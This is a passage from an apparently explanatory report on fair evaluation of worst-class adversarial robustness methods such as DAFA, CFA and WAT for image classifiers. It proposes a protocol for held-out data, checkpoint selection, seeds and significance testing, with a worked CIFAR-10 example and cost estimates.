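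| WAT | 46.3% | 47.0% | 28.6% | 28.8% |
| DAFA | 49.1% | 49.1% | 30.5% | 30.5% |

CFA beats DAFA on the average with its own schedule and loses to it with the common one, but the ranking on the worst class is the same in both cases. A common schedule can favour the method that was developed on it, so Lee and colleagues also trained DAFA on the other methods' schedules. DAFA still beat CFA on CFA's schedule, by 29.7% to 27.6%, and FRL on FRL's, by 29.1% to 25.8%.

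These comparisons make it unlikely that DAFA's lead over CFA and FRL comes from the schedule. Its lead over WAT is less certain. With the common schedule, that lead is 1.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 point if the reported standard deviations are across seeds.

The choice of DAFA's own parameter is also reassuring. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly class weights differ, and the paper lists results for four values:

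| $\lambda$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average robust accuracy | 49.5% | 49.1% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
| Worst-class robust accuracy | 26.1% | 30.5% | 32.0% | 29.3% |

The main CIFAR-10 results use a value of 1.0, although 1.5 scored higher on the worst class, so the published 30.5% is not the highest of the four test results. All four values beat TRADES, which scored 21.3%. For competing methods on CIFAR-100 and STL-10, Lee and colleagues tried several settings and reported the one with the highest worst-class accuracy. If they compared the settings on test images, this favoured the competing methods.

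### A protocol

The steps below combine practices from these papers with advice from other work, because none of the papers sets out a complete procedure. Steps without a cited source follow from the sampling errors and leaks described in earlier sections and are not established standards.

1. Before training, write down the groups, the perturbation radius, the selection criterion, the final attack and the smallest gain that would matter. Otherwise a researcher can try the worst class, the weakest 20% and the sum with the average, then report whichever looks best.

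2. Set aside held-out images before any training, and choose their number by the rarest group. Rice and colleagues and Pethick and colleagues both advise against stopping on the test set. A total of 3,000 images says little about the worst class if only ten of them belong to it. Methods that start from a trained network, such as FRL and FAAL, need extra care. If that network has already trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, no subset of them can serve as held-out data. The researcher must train a new starting network or find new images.

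3. Use separate images for learning class weights and for choosing checkpoints. WAT uses its held-out images for the weights, so a high score on them is no longer independent evidence. The damage is probably small, because WAT learns only 11 weights per epoch on CIFAR-10. It could be much larger for a method that fits part of the network to the held-out images. CFA's class-wise attack settings and DAFA's class weights avoid the problem because they come from training images.

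4. Give every method the same number of settings to try, the same number of runs and the same stopping rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz showed the value of equal tuning in work without attacks. The baseline should also get a chance to favour the weak class. Li and Liu tried a very simple way to do this by changing the weight of one hard class in TRADES by hand. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 increased worst-class accuracy by 23.1% and lowered the average by 0.09%, while a further rise to 0.25 lowered both. (Equal weights would be 0.1, so the first figure overstates the gain over ordinary TRADES.) A new method should beat a baseline with one such tuned weight, since otherwise its more complicated machinery adds nothing.

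5. After choosing the settings, train new networks with new seeds. In each run, choose the checkpoint on the held-out images by the rule fixed in advance. The lucky seed that won the search then has no influence on the final result.

6. Freeze the networks and test them once with AutoAttack or an attack of similar strength. Every attack in the results should face the same networks, because differences between runs can look like differences between attacks. If a disappointing result leads the researcher to change the method, the test images have become selection data. The next version then needs a new test set, or at least a clear statement that the researcher revised it after seeing the test results.

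7. Report the robust accuracy of every class and the number of test images behind it. Give the mean and standard deviation across seeds, a confidence interval for the difference between methods, and results for both the chosen and the last checkpoint, as Wei and colleagues do. The paper should also state how many settings and checkpoints the researcher compared, on which images and under which attack. With this information, readers can judge how much of a gain selection could explain.

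Under this protocol, someone who mainly needs a good average can stop on average accuracy instead of worst-class accuracy, provided that all methods follow the same rule. The worst-class result then measures how well the weakest class does when selection does not specifically target it.

### A worked example on CIFAR-10

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new method protects the weakest class in CIFAR-10 better than TRADES does. The researcher must decide how many of the 5,000 training images per class to hold out.

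The next table extends the earlier example of 20 checkpoints whose true worst-class accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points. The third column shows the standard error for one checkpoint at 25% accuracy. The fourth shows how far the chosen checkpoint's true accuracy exceeds a typical checkpoint's, and the last shows how far the chosen checkpoint's held-out score exceeds its true accuracy.

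| Held out per class | Share of training data | Standard error | Real gain from choosing | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 6.1 points | 3.1 points | 6.9 points |
| 100 | 2% | 4.3 points | 3.9 points | 4.3 points |
| 300 | 6% | 2.5 points | 4.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 500 | 10% | 1.9 points | 5.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 20% | 1.4 points | 5.3 points | 0.6 points |

Knowing the true accuracies exactly would add 5.6 points. Going from 100 to 300 held-out images per class adds almost a point, but going from 300 to 1,000 adds only half a point and removes another 14% of the training data. The researcher therefore holds out 300 images per class, or 3,000 in total, and trains on the other 47,000.

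For each method, the researcher tries four settings with one run each and compares the checkpoints from epochs 101 to 120, which gives 80 candidates. Suppose a method's worst-class accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, as it did for standard training in the CFOL experiments. If all four settings were equally good, the best would still appear 2.6 points better than average. If one setting were truly 3 points better than another, it would still score lower about one time in five. Averaging two runs of each setting would reduce this to about one in nine.

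The researcher then trains five new networks per method with the chosen settings, picks one checkpoint from each run and tests all ten networks with AutoAttack. The table shows the smallest true gain, rounded to whole points, that a standard significance test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time.

| Seeds per method | Claim about these test images | Claim about new images |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 points | 8 points |
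| 5 | 5 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 3 points | 4 points |
| Unlimited | 0 points | 2 points |

The last column includes the error from having only 1,000 test images in the class, which training more networks cannot remove. It assumes that the difference between the methods' success rates has a standard deviation of 25 points across images. A 1-point gain on the CIFAR-10 test set is therefore too small to support a claim that it would hold on new images.

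Suppose the five TRADES networks average 21% on the worst class and the five new ones 28%. The standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so the 95% interval for the gain is about 3 to 11 points. The researcher can claim that the new method protects the weakest class better under this attack and radius, but not that the gain is exactly 7 points. If the new method had averaged 23%, the interval would have included zero, and the researcher could not have concluded from five seeds that the methods differ.

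A claim about one particular network is easier to support. If the chosen network correctly classifies 280 of 1,000 images in its lowest-accuracy class, a one-sided 95% lower confidence limit for its accuracy on that class is 25.7%. The researcher can claim that accuracy under AutoAttack exceeds 25% in every class if each of the ten classes passes its own test at that threshold. As in the earlier test for comparing two networks, this requires no correction for the number of classes.

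### What the protocol costs

The example takes 18 training runs, eight for tuning and ten for the final comparison. The tuning runs can stop at epoch 120, since nobody needs their later checkpoints. The final runs should continue to epoch 200 so that the researcher can report the last checkpoint too.

Selecting a checkpoint can take little compute compared with training. Training with a 7-step attack computes about eight gradients per image, one for each attack step and one for the update. For 47,000 images and 120 epochs, that is about 45 million gradients. Testing 20 checkpoints on 3,000 held-out images with PGD-20 takes 1.2 million gradients, or 3% of the training total. GAMA-PGD with 100 steps, whose results are much closer to AutoAttack's on average, takes 6 million, or 13%.

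Running AutoAttack on all 20 checkpoints would probably take more compute than the training, because an image that survives it may go through around 2,000 gradient steps and then 5,000 queries from Square Attack. A sensible compromise is to rank the checkpoints with GAMA-PGD, run AutoAttack on the held-out images for the best three, and choose among those. Lee and colleagues spend no compute on selection, but they have to run the final attack on 15 networks per method.

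Losing training data to the held-out set may matter more in practice. Someone who plans to deploy a network can retrain it on all 50,000 images once the settings are fixed. No held-out images are then left for picking a checkpoint, and the best epoch of an earlier run is a poor guide because worst-class accuracy fluctuates a lot between epochs. Retraining should therefore use weight averaging and a stopping epoch fixed in advance. The retrained network also needs its own test result, since the figures from the comparison were measured on other networks.

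### Datasets with few images per class

STL-10 has only 500 training images per class, which makes selection difficult, but its 800 test images per class can make a final comparison fairly precise. With the main schedule, DAFA raised worst-class robustness from 7.7% under TRADES to 10.7%, a difference of 24 images. It also gained 2.3 to 3.0 points over TRADES when Lee and colleagues used the schedules of CFA, FRL and another competing method. DAFA therefore probably improves on TRADES, though the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

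In the same experiments on CIFAR-100, DAFA also beat TRADES on the worst class with all four schedules, by 0.6 to 1.0 points. But each class has only 100 test images, so each gain amounts to one image or less. One image that DAFA happens to classify correctly could account for all four results, because all the networks are tested on the same images. Repeating the experiment with other schedules or seeds therefore cannot make up for the lack of test images.

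Some alternatives help with small classes:

- **Cross-validation** makes better use of the training images. On CIFAR-100, a researcher can divide the 500 images of each class into five parts and train five networks, each without one part. Every image then serves once as held-out data. For a class with 5% accuracy, the sampling error falls from 2.2 points with 100 images to about 1.0 with 500. This multiplies the training cost by five, and it can select a setting or a rough stopping time but not a particular checkpoint, because the five runs fluctuate at different epochs.
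- **The weakest 20% of classes** give a steadier figure on datasets with many classes. On CIFAR-100, the researcher should pick the twenty classes from the baseline's held-out results. Picking them on the test set would make the baseline look worse than it is, because some classes would be on the list through bad luck. The full list of class accuracies is still necessary, since a new method may weaken a class outside the chosen twenty.
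- **A fresh test set** is the best remedy when earlier choices have used the old one, provided that it has enough images of the weakest class and comes from the same kind of source.

None of these protocols can validate a claim about a single class with very few test images. If two networks disagree on 10% of a class's 100 test images, a paired test would usually detect only accuracy differences of about 9 points or more. The worst classes on CIFAR-100 score between 0% and 4%, so the test would usually miss even a doubling of their accuracy. Showing an improvement would require more test images of that class.

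A comparison is also unsupported if the only labelled images of a group are in the test set and the researcher has already used them to choose the network. The same is true of unlabelled groups, since a network can fail completely on one without any sign of it in the class accuracies.
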